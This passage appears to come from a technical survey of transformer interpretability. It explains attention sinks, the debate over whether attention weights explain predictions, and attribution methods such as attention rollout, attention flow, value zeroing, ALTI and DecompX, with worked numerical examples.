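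Barbero and colleagues think that networks need sinks, at least for long texts, because sinks limit how much information mixes between positions. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the hidden states if they also removed the special token that opens the text. Sun and colleagues, however, removed sinks by giving each head a gate that can scale down the head's output depending on the current hidden state, and the models predicted text about as well as before. It seems that a network needs some way to switch a head off, and a sink is the one that ordinary attention provides. The evidence is incomplete because Sun and colleagues measured prediction on sampled sentences, not on the long texts that concern Barbero and colleagues.

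In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink that look the same in an attention map of transformers that process images. One kind, mostly in early and middle layers, has value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so it adds little to other positions. The other, mostly in deeper layers, has value vectors of normal length and adds nearly the same vector to every position, so it may be spreading shared information. They did not test language models, so their results don't show whether the second kind is common there.

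If the software adds no special opening token, the first token of the running example, "the key to the cabinets", is "the", and many heads will show a thick line from "cabinets" to that "the" for reasons unrelated to grammar. Some analysts delete the sink's column and rescale the remaining weights, but this can make a small weight look important. Suppose a head at "cabinets" gives 0.90 to the first "the", 0.06 to "key" and 0.04 to the other tokens. After rescaling, "key" has 0.60 and appears to dominate a head that may have added almost nothing. Whether the original 0.06 mattered depends on the length of the vector it multiplied, which the map doesn't show.

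### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether the words with the highest attention weights are responsible for the output. They tested LSTM networks rather than transformers. The LSTM read the text in both directions, a single attention layer averaged its hidden states, and a final layer chose an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and answering questions.

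Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other ways of scoring words, gradients and the change in the output when a word is left out. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means two methods rank the words identically and 0 means no relation. For film reviews, attention's agreement was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leaving words out. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, both figures were around 0.1. The two other methods generally agreed better with each other than with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, attention's agreement with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the LSTM causes the low agreement, because each of its hidden states may contain information about the whole text, while the attention map assigns that state's weight to one word.

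After the network had computed its hidden states, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights at random, or searched for weights that were as different as possible but left the output almost the same. In one negative review, the original map highlighted "waste" and an alternative map highlighted "was". With either map, the output was 0.01, a confident "negative". They argue that if both maps give the same output, neither can show why the network produced it. Such alternatives were easy to find in most tasks. One exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records, where a few words are enough to decide the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed a positive answer.

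In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the comparison with other scores convincing, but not the experiments with altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also hold that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second explanation does not refute the first.

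One test in "Attention is not not Explanation" fixed all attention weights at equal values and trained the network again. On news articles, the score hardly changed, from 0.964 to 0.960 out of 1, so attention contributed little and the task could not settle the dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions. Another test retrained the same network from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, this alone made the weights vary a good deal.

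In their strongest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to copy the first one's outputs while using different attention weights. This worked, though the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave both sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second network's weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, although in a task about anaemia the two sets did equally well.

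Jain and Wallace disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter about what an explanation has to be, but their positions are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace require an explanation to identify what was responsible for the output, and they argue that attention doesn't, because very different weights can produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish this faithful kind of explanation from one that is merely plausible to people, which can be valid even if other attention maps give the same output. They concede that anyone who wants a single faithful account from attention should hesitate. An analyst tracing how a network combines words wants the faithful kind, so both papers support caution. Attention maps may not work well as plausible explanations either. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports studies of whether such maps help people understand a model,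 and concludes that attention cannot serve as an explanation.

Another response is to ask why anyone needs attention when other methods already score words by importance. *Order in the Court* (2021) credits this question to Bastings and Filippova. There may be no good reason to use attention if one only wants a list of important words, but such a list does not show in which layer a word had its effect or by what route.

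### Whether a deep weight still refers to a word

Jain and Wallace's suspicion about hidden states applies more strongly to a transformer, which mixes information from different words again in every layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues studied this in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) and found two separate problems.

Different attention weights can produce exactly the same result. Suppose each value vector is a single number, and three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Brunner and colleagues prove that such alternatives generally exist once a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has numbers. A value vector has 64 numbers in BERT, so a paragraph of 66 tokens is long enough. It has 256 in pythia-1b, so the text needs 258 tokens. A five-token fragment is too short for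 this problem to arise in either model.

Their remedy, effective attention, subtracts the part of the weights that cancels out when the head averages the value vectors. In BERT's middle layers, this removes the peak in attention at the separator, which fits the idea that attending to the separator has little effect. The proof shows that other weights would give the same result, but not that the network could compute them, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies.

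The second problem is token identifiability, or whether a hidden state still represents the word at its position. For each layer, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden states back to the original embeddings, then matched each result to the closest token in the same sentence. Even in the last layer, this recovered the right token 93% of the time.

They also used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each hidden state. A token's median contribution to the state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the original one in 30% of cases. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the sentences averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is about six times an equal share. That is enough to tell which word was originally there, even though most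 of the content comes from elsewhere.

A weight from "cabinets" to "key" in a deep layer therefore connects two mixtures, each of which usually still contains information about its own word. This may not hold for GPT-type models. BERT learned to fill in words at their own positions, whereas a GPT-type model learns to predict the next word from each position, so its training does less to encourage preserving the current word.

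### Maps that survive scrambling

In January 2026, Abdelhalim and colleagues reported abandoning an attempt to use attention maps to study how models represent general and specific terms, such as "dog" and "Labradoodle". When they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the matching scores before the softmax, or swapped positions, the maps still looked linguistically structured. If that is right, a map that looks grammatical is poor evidence that the network is processing grammar.

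The result is worth taking seriously as a warning, but it is hard to weigh. The study reports its embedding results with named datasets and tables of scores, but covers its attention results in two short paragraphs with no figures. Abdelhalim and colleagues do not name the test sentences, give the amount of noise, or define "structured". A small amount of noise would barely change any attention map. Position may also explain part of the result, since heads that attend to the previous token and sinks at the first position don't depend much on which words are present.

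They also report that hidden states lose their connection to individual tokens by the middle layers. Their evidence is that a hidden state no longer points in nearly the same direction as the original embedding. Brunner and colleagues found that similarity also fell in BERT when they compared the vectors directly, but their trained map still recovered almost every token. The drop in similarity shows that the vectors have changed, but the word may still be recoverable.

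### Checks before believing a map

If a map shows a strong link from "cabinets" to "key" for a head in layer nine, the quickest check is to see how much attention that head gives to the first token, separators and punctuation before any rescaling. If these tokens receive 90%, the link may be a small remainder from a head that is doing almost nothing.

Next, the analyst should test the head on a few hundred sentences against the best fixed-distance guess, choosing the head on one half of the sentences and scoring it on the other so that a head that did well by chance isn't mistaken for a good one. The sentences should vary the distance between subject and verb, because when the two are adjacent, as in "the key opens", the test can't separate grammar from word order. It also helps to repeat the test on scrambled sentences and on a copy of the network with random weights. A head that scores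 just as well under these conditions isn't following grammar. Clark and colleagues used a random-weight control when they trained a classifier on all of BERT's heads together, keeping the model's embeddings but randomising the rest.

For long texts, effective attention shows whether the link remains after removing the part that cancels out. For deep layers, a trained map like Brunner and colleagues' shows whether the two hidden states still correspond to "key" and "cabinets". If they don't, the link is between two positions and should not be labelled with those words.

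None of these checks shows that the link affected the output. To test that, the analyst has to remove the link, or make the head's attention weights equal, and see whether the gap between the logits of "is" and "are" changes. If the gap stays the same, the head may still have had a role that other heads can take over.

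## Following attention through several layers

Attention weights in a deep layer link mixtures of words, so an analyst must combine them with the weights of every layer below to estimate how much of "key" has reached the position of "cabinets". Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods for this, attention rollout and attention flow. Both use only the attention weights and treat the network as a graph, with a node for each position in each layer and a weighted edge wherever one position attends to another.

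### One matrix per layer

Both methods start by reducing each layer to a single table. They average the attention weights over all heads, which gives a matrix $W$ with one row per position. They then account for the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema write the layer's update as $(W+I)V$, where $V$ stands for the old hidden states and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of $W+I$ sums to 2, so they halve it:

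$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

In effect, every position keeps half of its old content and takes the other half from the positions it attends to, which may include itself. This equal split is an assumption.

A small example with invented weights shows the arithmetic. It has three tokens, two layers and no mask, so "key" can attend to later words, as it could in BERT.

| Row | Attention to "key", "to", "cabinets" ($W$) | With the residual connection ($A$) |
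|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "key" | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, "to" | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25, 0.65, 0.10 |
| Layer 1, "cabinets" | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.30, 0.05, 0.65 |
| Layer 2, "cabinets" | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 |

### Attention rollout

Rollout multiplies the weights along each path through the graph and adds up the paths. Three paths lead from "cabinets" after layer 2 down to the word "key", one through each of the three positions after layer 1:

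$$0.05\times0.90 + 0.05\times0.25 + 0.90\times0.30 = 0.3275$$

The same sum gives 0.08 for "to" and 0.5925 for "cabinets", and the three shares add up to 1. The raw layer 2 weight on "key" is only 0.1, less than a third of its rollout share. Most of the rollout share (0.27) comes through the position of "cabinets", which picked up information from "key" in layer 1 and then attended mainly to itself in layer 2. Someone looking only at the layer 2 map might conclude that the subject hardly mattered.

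Summing over all paths is the same as multiplying the matrices, so for a network with $L$ layers the rollout is

$$\tilde{A} = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

To study one head, an analyst can use that head's weights in the top layer and the averaged weights in all the layers below. Abnar and Zuidema advise against following a head separately through the whole network, because each layer mixes its heads' outputs before passing them to the next layer.

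### Attention flow

Attention flow treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and computes the largest amount that could pass from one node to another. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge. For "key", the three paths can carry 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30, so the flow is 0.40. The flow for "to" is 0.15 and for "cabinets" 0.75. These flows are upper limits and can't be read as shares. They add up to 1.30 because the method computes each one separately, as if the other two tokens were sending nothing through the same edges.

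Adding up the paths works here only because no two of them share an edge. In deeper networks, paths often share edges. If two paths could each carry 0.15 but both run through an edge with capacity 0.2, they can carry only 0.2 in total. The method therefore needs a maximum-flow algorithm, a standard procedure for finding the most that a network with limited edge capacities can carry.

For a model with $d$ layers and a text of $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity as $O(d\cdot n^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2\cdot n^4)$ for flow. The rollout figure fits following a single position down through the layers; multiplying the full matrices in the ordinary way takes on the order of $n^3$ steps per layer. Flow requires much more computation in either case, since doubling the text's length multiplies its bound by 16. *FlowPrune*, a 2025 method, reduces the computation by removing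 parts of the graph before calculating the flow.

### The test on verb number

To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer on Linzen and colleagues' sentences to predict whether the missing verb should be singular or plural. The model uses GPT-2's layers without the mask and predicts from the hidden state of a special classification token. It was right 96% of the time.

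For 2,000 test sentences, they ranked the tokens by how much attention each received from the classification token. They compared this ranking with one from their blank-out test, which scores each word by the effect of replacing it. The table gives the rank correlations between the two.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
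| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow score much higher than raw attention when compared with blank-out. The gap is smaller when the comparison is with gradients, where raw attention scores 0.46, rollout 0.54 and flow 0.61.

In the first column, the raw weights of layer 1 correlate with blank-out at 0.69, about as well as the rollout of all six layers. These weights still refer to words because no mixing has taken place yet. The experiment shows that rollout and flow repair the maps of deep layers, but an analyst who only wanted to rank the words could have used the raw weights of layer 1.

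Rollout and flow also start at 0.32, well below raw attention, although in layer 1 they differ from it only by the residual term. Halving all the weights doesn't change their order, so the whole drop must come from the extra 0.5 that the residual term adds to the classification token's attention to itself.

Results for individual sentences are less clear than the averages. In a fragment about an "article" on large "systems", the model correctly predicted a singular verb, but rollout and flow both gave relatively high scores to the subject, "article", and the attractor, "systems". Flow tends to spread its scores over a set of words, while rollout is more focused, though not always on the right word. In "Mary convinced John of [his/her] love", with the pronoun hidden, only flow's scores matched the pronoun that BERT rated more likely.

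The good results did not extend to another model and task. When DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was trained to judge whether film reviews are positive, the correlations with gradients at the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. This test used only 100 sentences, but the correlations are too low for any of the three methods to be useful. The methods may work unusually well for verb number because a single noun determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

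In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) tried to use attention flow to explain why their models, which translate between English and Chinese, sometimes drop a negation, so that "bu xing" ("unfortunately") becomes "fortunately". They computed the flow from the part of the network that writes the translation back to the negation word. The average flow was between 0.70 and 0.91 whether or not the model had translated the negation, and the correlation between flow and outcome never exceeded 0.15.

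Tang and colleagues conclude that the information did get through and that the fault has another cause. They may be right, but flow is weak evidence for this. A high flow value means that a lot of information could have passed along the attention weights, but very little may have arrived.

### What the methods leave out

Rollout and flow use only a network's attention weights. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026), a study of a network that estimates a person's pulse from video, points out that ordinary rollout amounts to assuming that the value matrix is the identity, so that each position passes on its hidden state unchanged. Rollout therefore counts attention to a sink as a large transfer of information, even when the head adds almost nothing.

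Neither method includes the feed-forward part, so neither would register the eight neurons in pythia-1b that act on the subject's number.

Averaging the heads hides the ones that specialize. Suppose that one of pythia-1b's eight heads in some layer gives "key" a weight of 0.9 and the other seven give it 0.02 each. The average is 0.13, which the residual adjustment reduces to 0.065. If that one head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the last position, the most important link in the layer gets a weight of only 0.065.

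The assumed one-half also strongly affects the result. In the worked example, "key" has a share of 0.33. That share would be 0.61 if the calculation ignored the residual connection, and 0.14 if each position took only a fifth of its new content from attention. In BERT-type models, a position receives well below half of its content from other positions, so standard rollout probably overstates the mixing.

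These errors build up with depth. The rows of a rollout also become more alike, because each row is an average of the rows from the layer below. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured this in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 clinical and metabolic measurements, each with its own token. They calculated how much of a row's total weight would have to move to turn it into the row most different from it, using the two most different rows in each rollout. This was 17% with three layers, 0.08% with eleven and 0.00015% with twenty, although the models predicted age about equally well at every depth.

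If the same thing happened to the running example, rollout would give "key" almost the same share at "to" as at "cabinets". It could still rank the words, but it could not show which position had received information from which word, which was the reason for following the layers. Biccari and colleagues use rollout only to study how attention spreads, and warn against treating its scores as faithful attributions.

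### Why early tokens come out ahead

In a model that reads from left to right, the rows also become alike, and they converge on the first token. Suppose that every position in a three-token text divides its attention evenly among itself and the positions before it, so that no word is favored. After one layer, the last position's shares are 0.17 for the first token, 0.17 for the second and 0.67 for itself. After two layers, they are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. After 16 layers, the depth of pythia-1b, the first token's share is 0.98.

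The mask causes this drift because a position can take in content from other positions only if they are to its left. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the general result for attention without a residual connection in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. The first token's share tends to 1 as layers are added, whatever the text, if the network's matrices stay within certain bounds. The proof relies on the softmax, which never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so every token keeps influencing later ones, both directly and through the tokens in between.

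Abnar and Zuidema ran their analysis without a mask and advised that, before applying the methods to a masked model, users normalise for the number of positions each token can attend to. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) extends attention flow to masked models and encoder-decoder models.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) used gradients to measure how strongly each position influences the next-word prediction in ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. In many of them, the influence is highest at the beginning and end of the text and lower in the middle, which doesn't match the predicted collapse onto the first token.

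They then compared this profile with three versions of rollout, using a distance that is 0 when two profiles are identical and 1 when all their weight is at opposite ends of the text. The average distance from the measured profile was 0.62 for rollout without a residual connection and 0.60 for rollout with the usual one-half. Under the assumptions of their proof, any fixed share of attention, however small, eventually leads to the same collapse.

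In the third version, Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated the share of attention separately for each layer by comparing the length of the hidden state with that of the vector attention adds to it. The average distance fell to 0.09. Using blank-out instead of gradients gave a similar average distance of 0.10, compared with 0.63 for the one-half rule. When they made the output of attention 20% stronger or weaker in six of the models, the adjusted rollout correctly predicted whether influence would shift towards early or recent tokens in all 24 comparisons, though four of the measured shifts were too small to rule out chance.

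This is good evidence that one-half is a poor choice for large masked models. It doesn't show that the adjusted version finds the right word in a sentence, because the profiles are averages over 1,000 texts and the calculation removes the effect of the words as far as each model's design allows. An analyst could still use measured shares when computing a rollout for "the key to the cabinets", but would need to check the result for the first "the".

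### Generalized Attention Flow

Rollout and flow give the same numbers whether the analyst is explaining the output "is" or "are". *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) replaces the capacities used in flow so that the result depends on the chosen output. In one version, the capacity of an edge is the gradient of that output with respect to the attention weight. In the version that performed best, it is the attention weight multiplied by that gradient. Both versions set negative values to zero and average over the heads.

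The gradient captures much of what plain flow ignores. It measures how much an output changes when a head attends slightly more to "key", which depends on the value vector of "key" and on everything later layers do with it. But setting negative values to zero discards links that lower the chosen output, and the capacities contain no separate term for the residual connection.

They also changed how the method computes the flow. They connect all the positions of the last layer to a common source and all the input tokens to a common target, then solve a single problem for the whole graph instead of a separate one for every pair of nodes. A token's score is the amount that flows through it, so the standard result is one score per word and no longer a link between "cabinets" and "key".

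Solving for all the tokens at once can have more than one best solution. In the worked example, at most 1.0 can flow from "cabinets" to the three words together, but there are many ways to route it. "Key" can receive anything from 0.20 to 0.40, depending on which edges the algorithm fills first. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that this happens often in practice. They add a log barrier, which leaves exactly one best solution. The barrier is a penalty that rises steeply as the flow through an edge approaches zero or the edge's full capacity.

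*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) claims that attention flow scores are Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide a group's payoff among its members according to what each member adds, averaged over all possible subgroups. They are the only division with certain fairness properties, such as that the shares add up to the whole payoff and that members who contribute equally receive equal shares. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht object that Shapley values are unique by definition, so scores that depend on an arbitrary choice of routing can't be Shapley values. They prove that the scores from their own version of attention flow are Shapley values.

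The proof guarantees that the flow is divided consistently among the words, but not that the flow reflects what the network computed. The payoff in the proof is the flow itself, which the method computes once for the whole sentence rather than again for each subgroup of words. Each word therefore adds exactly its own flow to any subgroup, so its average contribution is also its own flow. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* calls the corresponding result for its own construction trivial.

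Azarkhalili and Libbrecht ran experiments on BERT models that classify reviews and news articles. They masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the fall in the probability of the original answer. A larger fall suggests that the method had found words the model relied on.

| Texts | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow | Flow with weight × gradient | Best method of another kind |
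|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 | 0.405 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 | 0.371 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 | 0.443 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 | 0.434 |
| News articles (AG News) | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 | 0.393 |

The gradient version beats plain flow on all five sets of texts, and by a wide margin on the longer film reviews. Those reviews are also the only texts on which it beats the best competing method by a large margin. Its lead over that method is tiny on Amazon reviews and news articles, and it loses on Yelp reviews. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute the Yelp result to slang and typing errors, though they did not test this. Rollout does worse than raw attention on four of the five sets, although it did better than raw attention on verb number.

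For a ten-word sentence, the method took about 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for rollout. The software supports only encoder-only models like BERT, so it can't be used on pythia-1b without changes. In *PR-XAI*, the same group (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) again builds a graph from attention weights and their gradients, but scores the words with PageRank instead of maximum flow. PageRank ranks the nodes of a network by the links between them.

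## Measuring what one word's vector adds to another's

Rollout and flow use only the attention weights. Several other methods also measure the vectors those weights multiply, because a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing.

### The length of a weighted vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, based such a measure on the fact that a head's output at position $i$ is a sum with one term for each position $j$:

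$$y_i=\sum_j a_{i,j}\,f(x_j)$$

Here the transformed vector $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the head has converted it back to the model's full number of dimensions. Kobayashi and colleagues measure position $j$'s contribution as the length of its term, $\lVert a_{i,j}f(x_j)\rVert$, which is the attention weight times the length of the transformed vector.

Suppose a head in BERT updates the position of "cabinets", giving a weight of 0.7 to a separator and 0.2 to the subject, "key". If their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2, the separator adds a vector of length 0.07 and "key" adds one of length 0.4, nearly six times as long. An attention map would still show a thick line to the separator and a thin one to "key".

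In BERT, the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector tend to offset each other for tokens with little meaning. When Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model, the rank correlation between the two was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for other tokens. This fits Clark and colleagues' view that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to add. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them short vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while rarity had almost no relation to the attention weight (0.06).

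Kobayashi and colleagues tested both measures on a German-to-English translation network. They matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight, or to the one with the longest weighted vector, and compared the pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. Two standard alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The network's error rates come from matching German words to the English word it had just received as input. Matching them to the word it was about to output gave an error rate of 41.4% even with lengths.

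The main weakness of this measure is that it ignores direction. If the vectors from "key" and "to" are long and point in opposite directions, they cancel each other out, but both still count as large contributions.

### Including the residual connection and normalisation

The heads produce only part of a new hidden state. The same group's follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extends the sum to include the residual connection and the layer normalisation that follows it in BERT. The residual connection is easy to include because it adds the old hidden state to the term for the position's own token.

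Normalisation takes more work. It subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each term can have its own mean subtracted. The standard deviation $s(y)$ does not split up in this way, but it is a single number for the whole vector, so every term can use the same one:

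$$\text{LN}\Big(\sum_j y_j\Big)=\sum_j \frac{y_j-m(y_j)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

This involves no approximation. The method then compares the length of the total contribution from other positions with the length of the position's own contribution. The mixing ratio is the share from other positions. The averages below are for BERT on Wikipedia text.

| What the measure includes | Share from other positions |
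|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Lengths of the weighted vectors | 85.2% |
| Attention weights with rollout's equal split | 48.6% |
| Lengths, with the residual connection | 22.3% |
| Lengths, with the residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% |

The same network seems to mix words' vectors almost completely or rather little, depending on which components the measure includes. The residual connection makes the biggest difference because the vectors it carries are much longer than those the heads produce. The mixing ratio also varies within the network, from 1.3% to 61.3%. It averages 37% in a tiny BERT with few layers and 15% in the large version.

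*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that the ratio counts all the information on the residual path as the position's own, although the hidden state there already contains information from other words.

The objection is right about what the ratio means, but a little mixing in each layer can still add up to heavy mixing overall. If each of BERT's twelve layers replaced 18.8% of a hidden state and none of the original content came back, only about 8% of the original content would be left at the end. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate a token's contribution to its own final state, and got 10.7%. The two calculations measure different things, so the agreement may be partly luck.

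### Value zeroing

An analyst can also remove one word's contribution and see what changes, instead of splitting a sum into parts. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces a method called value zeroing that does this. To measure what "key" adds to "cabinets" in layer nine, the analyst sets the value vector of "key" to zero in every head of that layer. The rest of the layer runs as usual, including the feed-forward part. The score is the cosine distance between the new and original hidden states for "cabinets", which measures how much the vector's direction has changed.

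The method does not change the queries or keys, so all the attention weights stay the same. Deleting the word "key" from the layer's input would also change where the heads attend, and the score would then mix two effects.

The main test used 4,276 English examples in which a single word, such as the subject, determines the right form of another word. The researchers used half of them to fine-tune a version of BERT and the other half to test the scores. After combining the layers by rollout, they measured each method's rank correlation with blank-out. For value zeroing, it was 0.26 in the original BERT and 0.31 in the fine-tuned one, compared with −0.10 and −0.07 for raw attention and 0.19 and 0.14 for the lengths of the weighted vectors. Value zeroing had the highest correlations, but they are still low, and rollout may be part of the reason.

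The single-layer results are more convincing. Vector lengths that included the residual connection and normalisation suggested that BERT hardly used the decisive word. Value zeroing, which also includes the feed-forward part, showed that BERT did use it. Value zeroing also gave the decisive word more weight in layers where a probe could more easily predict from the masked position whether the word was singular or plural (a correlation of 0.65 in the original BERT).

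Value zeroing can miss a contribution that two positions share. If "key" and "to" provide the same information about the subject, zeroing either one alone may barely change the hidden state's direction, and both will get low scores.

### Multiplying contributions across layers

Several methods multiply scores across layers as rollout does, but replace the attention weights with better measures. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) uses the lengths of the vectors that words add to one another. It includes the second normalisation in each BERT layer but leaves out the feed-forward part, because that part's non-linear function can't be split exactly into each word's contribution. The method gives each word one score for any chosen hidden state.

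They compared these scores with gradient-based ones in a BERT model that classifies film reviews. The rank correlation was −0.11 for attention weights, 0.44 for lengths alone and 0.73 for lengths with the residual connection. Adding the first normalisation reduced it to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. Adding one component can therefore make a measure much worse if another component that offsets it is left out. Gradients are a doubtful standard, since different gradient methods often disagree.

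Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replaced length with closeness to the result. Their method, ALTI, also leaves out the feed-forward part. If $t_j$ is the vector that position $j$ adds, including the effect of the residual connection and normalisation, and $y_i$ is the attention block's output, the contribution is

$$c_{i,j}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-t_j\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-t_k\rVert_1\big)}$$

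The subscript 1 means that the method sums the absolute values of a vector's numbers rather than their squares. Squaring would let the few unusually large numbers in BERT's hidden states dominate the sum.

For example, suppose "key" adds the vector (2, 0), "to" adds (1, 2) and "cabinets" adds (1, −2), so the total is (4, 0). Measured by length, "key" contributes least, at 2 compared with 2.24 for each of the others. ALTI gives "key" all the credit because the other two vectors are too far from the total to count, even though together they supply half of the 4. ALTI handles cancellation better than length does, but its cut-off at zero can discard real contributions.

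Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà tested ALTI on a fine-tuned BERT, using Linzen and colleagues' agreement sentences. They removed the highest-scoring words and averaged the fall in the probability of the model's answer over several removal rates. The average fall was 0.372 for ALTI, 0.317 for the best gradient method, 0.251 for GlobEnc and 0.108 for rollout. ALTI's advantage over GlobEnc seems to come from measuring closeness. Changing its distance measure to ordinary squared distance barely affected the result (0.374), while using lengths alone lowered it to 0.273. The second normalisation, which matters a lot for GlobEnc, hardly affected ALTI.

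Like rollout, neither method refers to a particular output.

### From contributions to logits

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* introduces ALTI-Logit, which measures contributions to a model's output. It takes the dot product of each vector that attention adds to the last position and a word's column in the output matrix. The result is the amount that vector adds to the word's logit. Because a hidden state in a deep layer mixes information from the input words, the method then uses ALTI to divide each amount among them.

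In the paper's example, a model continues "Once upon a" with "time". In one layer, the hidden state at "upon" adds 10 to the logit of "time", and the one at "a" adds 4. By then, the word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is

$$10\times\tfrac12+4\times\tfrac14=6$$

Without this step, "upon" would get all 10 from its own position and nothing from the other. The method adds up such contributions over all layers. Subtracting the scores for "are" from those for "is" then shows how much each word contributed to the choice between the two verbs.

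The researchers tested this on GPT-2 and other GPT-type models and checked how high each method ranked the word that determines the correct form. When GPT-2 had to choose between "has" and "have" in one example, ALTI-Logit picked out the subject, "report", while two gradient methods and deletion did not. ALTI-Logit and its simpler version without ALTI performed about equally well overall. Accounting for the mixing helped most in subject-verb agreement, where the subject may be far from the verb.

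ALTI-Logit gives each feed-forward part its own score instead of dividing that part's output among the words, so the words' scores do not add up to the full logit. In pythia-1b, the eight neurons that act on the subject's number would appear only within these feed-forward scores, with no link to "key".

### Carrying whole vectors forward

The methods above reduce each contribution to a single number before passing it to the next layer. Suppose "key" makes up a tenth of the hidden state at "to", but this tenth contains all the information there about whether the subject is singular or plural. A later head that reads only this information will carry forward the part that came from "key" and little else. A method that uses only the one-tenth figure will give "key" a tenth of the credit.

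*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this loss by keeping a separate vector for every input word at every position. In the running example, the hidden state above "cabinets" becomes a sum of five vectors, one for each token. Each vector goes through the attention and normalisation steps separately, using the weights and standard deviations from the original run. The vectors always add up to the true hidden state. DecompX also divides the network's constant terms, which belong to no word, among the five vectors.

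In the feed-forward part, DecompX has to approximate each neuron's non-linear function. It uses a straight line through zero and the point given by the neuron's actual input and output. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from "key" and −1 from "to", and its function turns the total of 2 into 1.6. The line then has a slope of 0.8, so "key" gets 2.4 and "to" gets −0.8, which add up to 1.6. The approximation works badly when a word switches a neuron off, because the output and the slope are then close to zero and the word gets almost no score for its effect.

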